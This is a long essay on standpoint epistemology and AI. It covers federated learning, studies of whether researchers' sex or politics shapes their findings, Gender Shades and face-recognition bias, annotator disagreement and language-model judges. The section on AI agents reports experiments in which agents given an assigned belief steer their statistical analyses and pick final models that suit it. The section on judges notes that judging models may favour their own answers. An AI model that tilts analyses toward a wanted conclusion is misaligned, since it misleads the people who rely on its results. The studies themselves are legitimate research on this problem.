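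More accurate software can still benefit people. If better data helps a program detect a skin cancer it would otherwise miss, the patient gains, whoever owns the program. Keyes and Creel's argument is strongest where the main danger comes from the system's use rather than its errors.

They propose federated learning as a partial solution. Normally a company gathers everyone's data in one place and trains a model there. In federated learning, the data stay on each person's phone. The phone trains its own copy of the model, say to suggest the next word in a message, and sends back only the changes. In the usual method, a central computer then averages the copies, giving more weight to phones with more data. If phone k has nₖ examples, all the phones together have N, and wₖ is the value that phone k has found for one of the model's settings, then

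new value = (n₁/N) × w₁ + (n₂/N) × w₂ + …

This keeps private messages from the company, but the average still favours the majority. Suppose a hundred phones hold equal amounts of data. The best value of a setting is 1 for 95 of their owners and 0 for the other five, who speak a different dialect. The shared value will be 0.95, almost exactly what collecting the same messages centrally would have produced. The company also still decides what the model is for.

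Keyes and Creel therefore prefer multitask federated learning, in which people can train models for several purposes at once, including their own. The five dialect speakers could keep a separate model that suits them, or work with other groups on something the company had never thought of. Adam's language program would suit this approach well, because its builders would not have to hand over thousands of women's conversations to a single owner.

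Different models may also give different answers, and Keyes and Creel would sometimes like users to see this. They describe Rodrigo Ochigame's proposal for searching scientific papers. In his example, nine of the first ten results for "climate change" come from North America and Western Europe, and one from Latin America. His "divergent shuffle" would show two from each of five regions. Readers would discover research they might otherwise never have found, but a paper's region is a rough guide to its perspective, and some of the papers the shuffle displaces may have better evidence. Keyes and Creel do not want variety everywhere. They think doctors would rightly abandon a diagnostic program that deliberately avoided suggesting the most likely condition.

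They also say that multitask federated learning does not by itself settle whose knowledge counts. It does not change how the data was produced or whether other people take the contributors seriously. Somebody must still write the software, and most people cannot inspect what it does on their phones. Machine learning also usually needs a lot of data, which small groups rarely have. Five dialect speakers who keep their own model control what it is for, but it may suggest words badly because it learns from so few messages. They can improve it by joining with speakers of related dialects, but must then agree with them on which words it should suggest.

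## Does it matter who does the research or builds the system?

People who want dialect speakers to train their own language model expect it to differ from one that a large company would make. Gebru similarly wrote that a technology's creators determine whose values are in it. These are claims about cause and effect, and Pinnick demanded data for such claims in 1994. Social scientists have since collected some by counting what men and women publish and patent, giving many teams the same data to analyze, and running experiments on programmers and AI agents.

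The claim that it matters who does the work is easier to test in three parts. People's social position might affect which questions they ask, how they analyse their data, or how well the systems they build work. Any one of these can be true without the others. For instance, a woman may be more likely than a man to study heart attacks in women, but analyse the results the same way he would.

### Which questions people ask

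Mathias Wullum Nielsen and colleagues examined more than 1.5 million medical research papers for a link between the researchers' sex and their subject matter. The papers date from 2008 to 2015, according to Elhuyar, a Basque science magazine. After adjusting for country, disease and area of medicine, they found that papers with more women authors were more likely to analyse sex or gender, for example by checking whether a disease takes a different course in men and women.

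They could not tell what caused the link. As Medical Xpress (2017) reported, women may pay more attention to sex and gender, or they may choose fields where researchers already consider these important. The adjustment for disease accounts for the simplest version of the second explanation, in which women study breast cancer and men study prostate cancer. But a woman who studies heart disease may still have joined her laboratory because it compares the sexes. Nielsen thought the influence could run both ways, and that more attention to sex and gender might draw more women into research.

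A larger study found a similar pattern in a simpler measure, whether a paper reports sex. According to Times Higher Education's *Diversity concerns as biomedical papers 'ignore sex as variable'*, researchers in the United States and Canada examined more than 11.5 million papers from 1980 to 2016 and found that those with women as both first and last author were significantly more likely to report it. In medicine, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually leads the group.

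Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) asked the same question about inventions. They analysed the text of US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. For mostly female teams, the figure was 18%, according to AFP. Koning explained in The Conversation that the sample contained 441,504 patents, and that a program from the US National Library of Medicine classified each as having a female focus, a male focus or neither.

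The difference held across decades and research areas. In an earlier version of the work, *Female Inventors and Inventions*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019) also found it among patents on the same disease topic. It was stronger when a woman worked alone or led the team. These findings make it less likely that the difference arises only because women work in fields such as gynaecology. They fit the idea that women choose to invent for women, although managers could produce the same pattern by assigning women to products for women.

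The practical effect of a 35% difference depends on how common patents on women's health are. Suppose that 10% of men's patents and 13.5% of women's focus on women's health. Women's share of biomedical patents rose from 6.3% to 16.2% over about three decades, according to the McGill Reporter. If we treat every patent as the work of one sex, then at the later share 1,000 patents would include 162 by women, about 22 of them on women's health, and 838 by men, about 84 of them on women's health. Men would still have produced about four-fifths of the women's health patents. If women had held half the patents, the total on women's health would have risen from about 106 to about 118. Over hundreds of thousands of patents, a gap of this size adds up to the thousands of missing inventions that Koning and his coauthors describe. The estimate assumes that the additional women would have had the same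 interests as the women who were already inventing.

Koning's interest in the subject fits Harding's view that men can start from women's lives. He told AFP that he became interested when his partner developed a dangerous form of high blood pressure after giving birth and the couple found the technology for mothers disappointing. These studies describe averages over very large groups, which are consistent with a man asking the question first.

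### What observers write down

In *Raising Darwin's Consciousness*, Hrdy blames biases in observation, method and ideology for early primatologists' neglect of female monkeys. According to Bueter, the field began to change when more women and feminists entered it. These newcomers reported competition between females, cooperation between males, and contact between males and infants. They also objected that earlier researchers had generalized from baboons to all primates, including humans.

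Jeanne Altmann's sampling rules were part of this change. In *Observational Study of Behavior* (1974), she suspected that investigators often chose a sampling method without realising it. She gave an example from her work with her husband, Stuart Altmann, in which their records showed a peak in baboons' social behaviour around midday. But the two were more likely to take a midday break if nothing interesting was happening, so the middays they recorded were probably livelier than most.

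The same kind of error can create a false difference between the sexes. Suppose that male and female monkeys each start ten fights a day, but males fight more noisily. An observer who writes down whatever catches her eye might record eight of the males' fights and four of the females'. From her notes, males will seem twice as aggressive. If she instead picks animals at random from each sex, watches each for the same length of time and records every fight it starts, the difference should disappear. Altmann also pointed out that nobody can say a dominant male mates more often than a subordinate one without knowing how long observers watched each.

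Philosophers disagree about whether this episode shows the value of a standpoint or only of a better method. Altmann's paper supports the second reading, since she argued entirely in terms of validity, which she defined as reducing the number of other plausible explanations for the data. Math4Science traces the paper to her mathematical training, her experience of data analysis and her observations of primates in Kenya.

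Haraway (1988), in *Primatology Is Politics by Other Means*, treats primatology as a field where gender, knowledge and power are entangled, partly because women contributed so much to it. Some changes in the field had little to do with stricter sampling. As Bueter recounts, Dian Fossey and Jane Goodall let the animals see them, imitated the animals' behaviour and gave them names instead of numbers, and critics called this unscientific.

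Altmann's paper suggests how to divide the credit between her rules and the women who entered the field. She assumed that the observer had already chosen a research question and which behaviours to study, and she said that she would not discuss how to choose them. She showed how much this leaves open by listing five meanings of the question "Are males more aggressive than females?" It could mean that males start more fights, that they spend more of the day fighting, or that their attacks do more damage. Her rules help an observer answer any of these questions fairly, but an observer could follow them and never ask whether females compete with one another. The women who entered the field may have mattered most in getting that question asked.

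This is still a plausible reading of one history, in which the researchers, their methods and their theories changed within a few years of each other. A proper test would have men and women watch the same troop, some using Altmann's rules and some not. If the rules removed any difference between men's and women's notes, following them would be enough at the note-taking stage, whether the observers were men or women.

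### What teams find in the same data

Altmann's observers disagreed partly because they had recorded different events. To find out whether people also disagree when they share the same data, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin. The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The results ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Because red cards are rare, a ratio of 1.31 means that dark-skinned players were about 31% more likely to receive one. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

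Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 2022) ran a larger version on a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the results of an international survey and figures on immigration. Everyone who finished became a coauthor whatever they found, so nobody had to produce a striking result to get published. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect and then designed their own tests.

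Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. Slightly more than half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams also stated their conclusions in words, and some gave a separate conclusion for each measure of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of the 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

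Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences. They identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, and measured the researchers' expertise, attitudes to immigration and prior belief in the hypothesis. The teams' decisions explained 2.6% of the variance (spread) in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. In all, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

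The study can't show that people's positions matter as little as that last figure suggests. A team's politics is the same in all its models, so it can't explain why those models differ. Even between teams, though, 82.4% of the variance stayed unexplained. The study also reports mainly on researchers' skills and opinions, while a standpoint theorist would have wanted to know whether a researcher had ever been an immigrant or lived on welfare.

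Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data contained two main measures of immigration and six of support for welfare, including pensions and housing. If immigration reduced support for public housing but not for pensions, two teams could find different effects without contradicting each other. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate the common situation in which social scientists have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are reasonable, because some of the spread comes from a vague question, and published research often starts from questions that are just as vague.

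### The dispute over researchers' politics

Nate Breznau later went back to the same data with the economist George Borjas and reached a different conclusion. Before the analysis began, the 71 teams had been asked whether their country should relax or toughen its immigration laws. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) sorts the teams by their answers.

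| Team's view of immigration | Number of teams | Average estimate, unadjusted | Average quality score from other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Against | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

On this scale, an estimate of 0.01 means that support for welfare rises by one percentage point when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The unadjusted averages were close together. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap between the teams for and against immigration grew to 0.085, which was statistically significant. Five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of this gap, including whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals. The scores in the last column came from researchers who read descriptions of the models without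 knowing which teams had built them or what results they gave. These researchers rated the moderate teams' models highest.

Borjas and Breznau explained why the 2022 study had missed this. Suppose that teams in favour of immigration tend to measure it by yearly arrivals, and that this choice raises the estimate. A statistician who compares only teams that made the same choice will conclude that politics makes no difference, because politics affected the estimates through that choice. This is a sound objection to the main analysis in 2022. But Breznau and colleagues had also compared researchers' attitudes with their results without adjusting for any of the teams' decisions, and found no significant association that way either.

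The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026) that the new result depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines. Four teams each had a combination of disciplines that no other team shared. When a statistical model adjusts for a category that contains only one team, it attributes whatever is unusual about that team to the category, so the team's results no longer count for or against an effect of politics. These four teams had supplied 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these estimates counted, the effect was no longer significant.

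Borjas and Breznau ran 883 alternative models and found an effect of ideology in 88.2% of them, using a fairly lenient test of significance. According to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found an effect in only three, all of which kept the disputed choices. Both counts can be correct, because each pair decided which choices to vary. Borjas and Breznau reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that they see no reason to change their conclusions.

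A result that depends on how one treats four teams is weak evidence for a general effect, whoever is right about the coding. Only nine teams opposed immigration, and Borjas and Breznau called their analysis exploratory. They also noted that researchers who opposed immigration may have hidden their view from the organisers, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

An experiment suggests one way that expectations could affect results. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, gave a programming task to people applying for research jobs at an international organisation. They randomly varied whether a simple mistake in the code led to an expected or an unexpected answer. Applicants were 20% more likely to find the mistake when the answer was unexpected. If people with different politics expect different answers, they will tend to leave different mistakes in place,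 even if they are all honest. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not compare people with different politics.

### When AI agents do the analysis

Experimenters can't assign political views to researchers at random, but they can do something similar with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write and run their own code. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the immigration data and a short paragraph stating a belief for or against the idea that immigration increases support for welfare. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The experiment used 20 agents for each belief on each of four questions. The other three questions were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and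 body weight.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results. Their results were almost the same at first, but diverged as the agents decided what to try next. For example, two agents on the immigration question found nearly the same negative relationship. The agent with the anti-immigration belief accepted it, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The agents then widened the gap by choosing final models that suited their assigned beliefs. A smaller gap appeared even after the experimenters scrambled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

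An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and for 31 of these, most of the experts assigned to the report found no major error. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a person who wants a particular answer can afford to run many analyses and publish the one that best supports it.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief alone. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one on red cards. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible only modestly changed how often they supported it. Telling them to look for support changed this much more. The rate of support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and those most strongly encouraged to find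 support. More than half of the runs told to seek support failed an automated validity check, compared with less than a quarter of the others, but large differences in support remained among the runs that passed.

The two studies may disagree because Miao and colleagues made every agent look at 100 results before choosing one, which gives a belief many chances to influence the outcome. Miao and colleagues also report that their agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing politics. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute the human gap used in that comparison, but the experiment on the agents does not depend on that gap.

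Agents can also disagree when nothing about them differs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model's analysis of one dataset changed between runs with identical settings. Some of the variation between human teams may be just as accidental. Lists of decisions drawn up in advance also miss many that are made in practice. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the prepared categories, and at least one such decision changed a conclusion. Similar omissions may be part of the reason Breznau's team left so much unexplained.

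These experiments show that a belief can steer an analysis without producing obvious faults. They provide less evidence about standpoints, because an agent that has read a paragraph in favour of immigration has no life experience to compare with anyone else's. Such an agent can be used to test how an opinion affects an analysis, but not how lived experience does.

Miao and colleagues propose using the same agents as a safeguard. The agents would run many analyses of a question to calculate the "m-value" of a published claim, the probability that an analysis would produce a result at least as extreme. If human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of those analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. In the immigration study, 13.5% did. This method compares a claim with analyses from many positions instead of seeking one from no position, which is close to what Longino wanted from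 a scientific community. But agents built on one language model may all overlook the same possibility, and an unusual analysis is sometimes correct.

### How well the finished system works

None of the teams or agents that studied immigration could check their answers, because nobody knows the true effect. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) chose a task with known answers. They had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics test scores, and compared 8.2 million predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people. Some engineers received representative training data, while others received a sample of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at mathematics. The experimenters also gave some engineers a reminder about bias or technical advice on correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

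*Biased Programmers?* attributes most of the bias in the predictions to biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers' behaviour. VentureBeat reported that engineers with better data spent more hours on their programs, perhaps because the extra work brought more benefit.

The engineers' own sex and ethnicity made little difference to how biased their programs were. VentureBeat reported, however, that engineers from the same group tended to make the same errors, and that this was especially true of men. A company that combines several programs can therefore gain from a mixed team even if no group is better than another. Suppose that two programs make errors of equal variance σ², and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. If the company averages their predictions, the variance of the error is

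(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging leaves 90% of the original variance if two men's errors have a correlation of 0.8, but 60% if a man's and a woman's errors have a correlation of 0.2. These correlations are invented, and the real benefit could be smaller. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that every program shares, such as one from the training data. Harding found that repeating experiments has the same weakness, and a varied team doesn't fix it here because all its members learn from the same unrepresentative sample.

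The experimenters assigned the training data at random, but they could not assign anyone's sex or ethnicity, so the evidence about the data is stronger than the evidence about the engineers. The engineers also had little chance to show the kind of influence Gebru had in mind, because somebody else had chosen the task, collected the data and decided what counted as a good prediction. An engineer who thought that nobody should predict people's mathematical ability from their backgrounds could not have acted on that view within the experiment.

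The experiment also dates from a time when engineers wrote such programs themselves. In the studies by Miao and by Bertran, AI agents wrote the code, and people supplied the data, the question and the instructions. Bertran and colleagues found that changing the language model could substantially change the conclusions, even with the same instructions. If many engineers now rely on the same model, their programs' errors may be more alike than if they had written the code themselves, and hiring a more varied team would help less. Cowgill's design could test this, because it measures errors against known scores.

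### Which claim has the best support

The strongest evidence is for the claim that who does the research affects which questions are asked. Three groups of researchers used different measures on very large collections of papers and patents, and all found that women pay more attention to sex differences or women's health. The cause is less certain, since no one assigned researchers to fields at random. A field's interests may partly determine how many women work in it, but that would not explain why the difference persists among inventors working on the same disease, unless employers steer women towards these topics.

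The evidence is strong that capable people disagree when they analyze the same data. The evidence that their politics explains the disagreement is weak and disputed, and hardly anyone has tested the effect of social position as standpoint theorists understand it. The experiments on AI agents are the best evidence that beliefs can affect an analysis, but they don't show how large the effect is among people.

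The claim about finished systems has the least support. The only evidence for or against it here is one experiment with one task, in which the training data mattered much more than who wrote the program. That result counts against the word "determines" in Gebru's claim, at least for engineers who are given their data. The people involved could still have a large influence earlier, when somebody decides which people's test scores to collect. The evidence from medicine suggests that such decisions depend partly on who makes them.

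## Who labels data and tests systems

The AI engineers who predicted people's mathematics scores could check their predictions against the actual scores, but most developers have no such record. If a program is meant to recognise insults or give helpful answers, someone has to decide what it should have done in each case, so its test score depends on those decisions as well as on the program.

### How a test score is made

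Suppose a newspaper wants a program that hides insulting comments on its website. The developers first choose a task, in this case sorting comments into "insulting" and "acceptable". They collect perhaps 1,000 old comments from the site and pay annotators to label each one. Several annotators usually read the same comment, so the developers merge their labels into a single verdict. They treat these verdicts as the "ground truth" and score the program by the share of them it matches. If other developers use the same comments and labels to compare their own programs, the collection becomes a benchmark.

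People's positions can affect each of these steps. A reader who had received threats might have chosen a different task, because a threat can be polite. Old comments come from people who stayed on the site, so they leave out anyone the insults drove away. The annotators rely on their own sense of what is rude. When they disagree, developers usually take a vote or an average, or ask an expert to decide. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues point out in *Label from Somewhere* (2026) that the resulting label does not record who disagreed or why.

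The choice of examples can narrow a test before anyone labels them. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, describe how researchers built large collections of faces by running face-finding software over photographs from the internet. Any kind of face the software missed would also be missing from the collection, so a test on it could not reveal the fault. One influential collection was about 78% male and 84% white. A team reported 97.35% accuracy on it in 2014 without breaking the figure down by race or sex, so readers could not tell how well the system worked for women or for people who were not white.

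Averaging can hide a failure even when the examples include everyone. Suppose the newspaper's program is right 99% of the time on comments in standard English, which make up 80% of the test set, and 65% of the time on comments in a dialect, which make up the rest. Its score is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 65% = 92.2%

A reader who sees only this figure will not learn that the program gets more than a third of the dialect comments wrong. If the developers had collected only 5% of their comments from dialect speakers, the same program would have scored 97.3%.

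Merging the labels also loses information about who disagreed. Suppose ten annotators read 100 comments that mock people's accents, and for each comment seven choose "acceptable" and three choose "insulting". A majority vote labels all 100 "acceptable". If the same three people objected every time, the vote has erased their consistent judgement, and a program that agreed with them would score zero on these comments.

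Yet voting is a sensible way to correct careless mistakes. Suppose instead that every comment has a right answer, that each of the ten annotators gives it 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. More than half of them will then be right on about 85% of the comments, with a tie on another 10%, so the merged labels will be better than any one person's. A seven-to-three vote on a single comment may reflect either careless mistakes or a consistent disagreement by the same three people. Developers can tell which only if they record who gave each label. Reporting "30% insulting" instead of the majority verdict preserves the size of the minority, but doesn't show whether it was the same three people each time.

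### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female. They first looked at the available benchmarks. In a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

They therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations were at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", partly because someone judging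 from a photograph could easily be off by one type. They inferred each person's sex from names, titles and appearance, and acknowledged that using two categories left out transgender identities.

The programs made these errors in 2017:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
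| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Gebru later gave the highest rate as 35.5%, slightly above the figure in the original paper. The figures in the last column depend heavily on who is in the test. If IBM's program had been tested on the government benchmark's mix of people, and its error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

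Buolamwini and Gebru split their results by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people who call themselves Black in the United States have many shades of skin. Skin type also affects photographs, since manufacturers often choose default camera settings that suit lighter skin. They split the results by sex as well, because either split alone would have missed how badly the programs did on darker-skinned women.

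Gebru writes that both women's life experiences and their reading of Black feminist work led them to combine the two. She recalls a 1976 case in which Black women sued General Motors for discrimination. They lost because the company employed both women and Black people, although the women were secretaries and the Black people were men in the factory. Legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used this case to explain "intersectionality", the idea that a person can face discrimination that appears only when one considers her race and sex together.

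The two researchers also tested whether the errors could be explained by the African parliaments publishing worse photographs. South Africa's portraits were consistent in quality and included people of many skin types. Among these portraits, Microsoft's system made errors only on darker-skinned women. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since it might be correlated with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

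*Gender Shades* used ordinary measurement to expose a partial view. Its authors' position helped them decide what to count, much as Harding recommended, but readers don't need to share that position to check whether a program classified a woman as a man. This is probably one reason the companies found the result hard to dismiss.

The companies received the paper in December 2017, before its publication. All three had released new versions of their programs by the following August, when researchers repeated the test. The gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Public criticism therefore seems to have helped, although the companies may partly have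 tuned their programs to this kind of portrait.

IBM had run its own version of the test, counting only the cases in which its program was more than 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The repeat test found 17%. IBM also gathered a more varied set of faces from the photograph site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this. In June 2020, during protests against racism, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to the police, at least for a time.

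### What official tests found later

Most official tests concern a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that most programs it had tested varied in accuracy between demographic groups. A program can err by failing to match two pictures of one person (a false negative) or by matching pictures of two different people (a false positive).

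The programs have improved since then. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the rate of missed matches in one NIST test of high-quality photographs fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. But false positive rates still differ by large factors between groups. Among the ten best programs, the rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. For the top program in March 2025, it ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that such gaps persisted in September 2026.

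NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false negatives depend strongly on the photograph, such as whether the lighting suits a person's skin or the camera suits their height. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and may arise when a group is scarce in the training data. The measurements are also limited because NIST uses country of birth as a rough substitute for race. The Federation of American Scientists adds that some visa photographs may have the wrong name attached, possibly more often in some countries than in others, so a correct output would count as an error. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company said he finds differences of only about 1.5 times in practice.

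The harm from an error also depends on how people use the output. By March 2026, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a false facial recognition match in at least nine documented cases, and most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a program matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police had no other evidence supporting the match.

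British police searched their database of custody photographs with a face-recognition program that gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and they had to choose how high the score must be to count as a match. Britain's national measurement laboratory tested the program. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that, at a low setting for the match score, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At these rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce a false lead in 4 searches if the people were all white and in 550 if they were all Black.

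Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces complained that a more accurate version of the software produced fewer potential suspects, and won permission to keep using the biased one. This is a problem of inductive risk in which the people who chose the setting were not the ones who would suffer from its false positives. In December 2025 the Home Office reported in its *Summary* of tests on a replacement program that the new program could search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation, but the police will still choose which settings to use.

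### Whose judgement becomes the label

Annotators who judge whether a remark is insulting have no record that can settle the answer, as an identity document can when they judge whether two photographs show the same person. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people with a range of political views to rate posts for toxicity. Conservatives, and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, as toxic. A developer who hired annotators mostly from one group would get a program that applied that group's standards.

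NLPositionality, a 2023 study by Sebastin Santy and colleagues, measured whose judgments existing datasets and models match most closely. The researchers had 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries relabel examples from datasets on hate speech and socially acceptable behaviour, then compared their answers with the original labels and several models' outputs. Agreement was highest for Western, white, college-educated and young people, and lowest for groups such as non-binary people and non-native English speakers.

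Background does not always matter this much. In 2022 Laura Biester and colleagues compared men's and women's labels in four datasets and mostly found no significant difference. In 2024 Shayan Alipour and colleagues studied how closely language models' judgements of offensive language matched those of different groups. Race had some effect, but it was inconsistent across datasets, and other factors, such as how hard a text was to judge, explained more of the variation. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women may therefore gain little for one task and still miss the difference that matters for another. This fits Wylie's advice to investigate the effects of position case by case.

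The options given to annotators also matter. Arzberger and colleagues cite a recent finding by Zhang and others that people's preferences vary far more than language models' answers do, partly because annotators usually compare very similar responses. If both answers to a grieving user recommend a therapist, an annotator who would have recommended a priest can't express that by choosing between them.

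### Tasks that have right answers

One objection is that the correct label often doesn't depend on who provides it. A sum has one answer, a biopsy can show whether a shadow was a tumour, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. If annotators disagree about such a case, at least one is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists also treats face matching as a problem with an "objectively correct solution".

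The objection is sound, and *Gender Shades* depended on it. It limits what a critic can infer from an annotator's identity, because learning who labeled a biopsy does not make the label doubtful. But it covers only one step in making a score. Somebody still decides whose faces to include, how to average the results, and which error is worse. The visa photographs with wrong names also show that the record of a definite fact can be unreliable.

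The objection can also favour a minority. Suppose seven annotators mark a phrase in African American English as hostile, and three who grew up with the dialect recognise it as a friendly greeting. The seven have misunderstood the phrase because their social position kept them from knowing something the other three knew. Standpoint theorists value a social position for this kind of knowledge. The case is different when everyone understands a joke about a politician's weight and some people find it cruel. More knowledge may not settle that disagreement, and the newspaper has to choose a standard and take responsibility for it.

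When annotators disagree, developers can often tell whether mistakes are the cause by letting the annotators explain their labels to one another. If people change their labels when they learn what a phrase means, the first labels contained mistakes. If they understand one another and still disagree, a vote won't reveal a right answer, though it may be a reasonable way to set a rule.

### Annotators who reflect on their own position

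Arzberger and colleagues tried asking annotators for explanations during labelling, a method they called "reflexive annotating". Earlier datasets had recorded facts such as annotators' age and nationality, but those facts do not show which part of a person's background affected a given label.

Thirty people recruited through a crowdwork website first wrote down their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a skincare product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, linked each one to parts of their identity, and explained the connection. Five of them later gave hour-long interviews.

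Different parts of an annotator's background came up in different tasks. One Black woman cited her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the skincare one. People of the same gender could also read the same line in opposite ways. The phrase "flawless fairness you truly deserve" in the skincare advertisement pleased a Black woman who was unhappy with her skin, while a white woman took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Some annotators changed their minds. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly.

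The explanations did not always match the tags. One woman wrote mainly about people who could not afford luxury products, but tagged the passage "gender". Other annotators wrote only one word. The researchers interpret these short answers as a choice to withhold effort or emotion, although some annotators may not have understood the task or may have wanted to finish quickly. Some found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to admit to privilege, and one worried about who would see the information.

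All thirty people used the reflective version, with no comparison group doing ordinary annotation, so the study cannot show how much reflection changes labels or whether labels made this way would produce a better program. The instructions asked people to connect their judgements with their identities, which may have led some to find connections that had not influenced them. The two texts were also full of deliberate cues about fairness. The study does show that explanations can contain information that a table of ages and ethnicities would miss, such as the point about native speakers, which readers can check against the advertisement.

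The method is slow. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts and were paid £9 an hour, or about £4.80 each. The researchers suggest saving the method for difficult or high-stakes cases. They also warn that several personal details together may identify an annotator who gave no name.

The researchers describe the result as stronger objectivity in Harding's sense. But Harding asked researchers to examine their own assumptions, and in a commercial version of this method the worst-paid people in the process would do most of the self-examination. These researchers did publish a statement of their own position. A company that required self-examination only from its annotators would learn a great deal about their lives without having to explain why it chose the task.

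### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace annotators with another language model. They show the judging model a question and two answers, ask it which is better, and repeat this thousands of times. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that judging models could favour an answer because it came first or was longer, and saw signs that some favoured their own answers.

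Testers can deal with the first of these biases by asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge picks the first answer both times, the tester can count the pair as a tie. Length is harder to handle because a longer answer is sometimes better.

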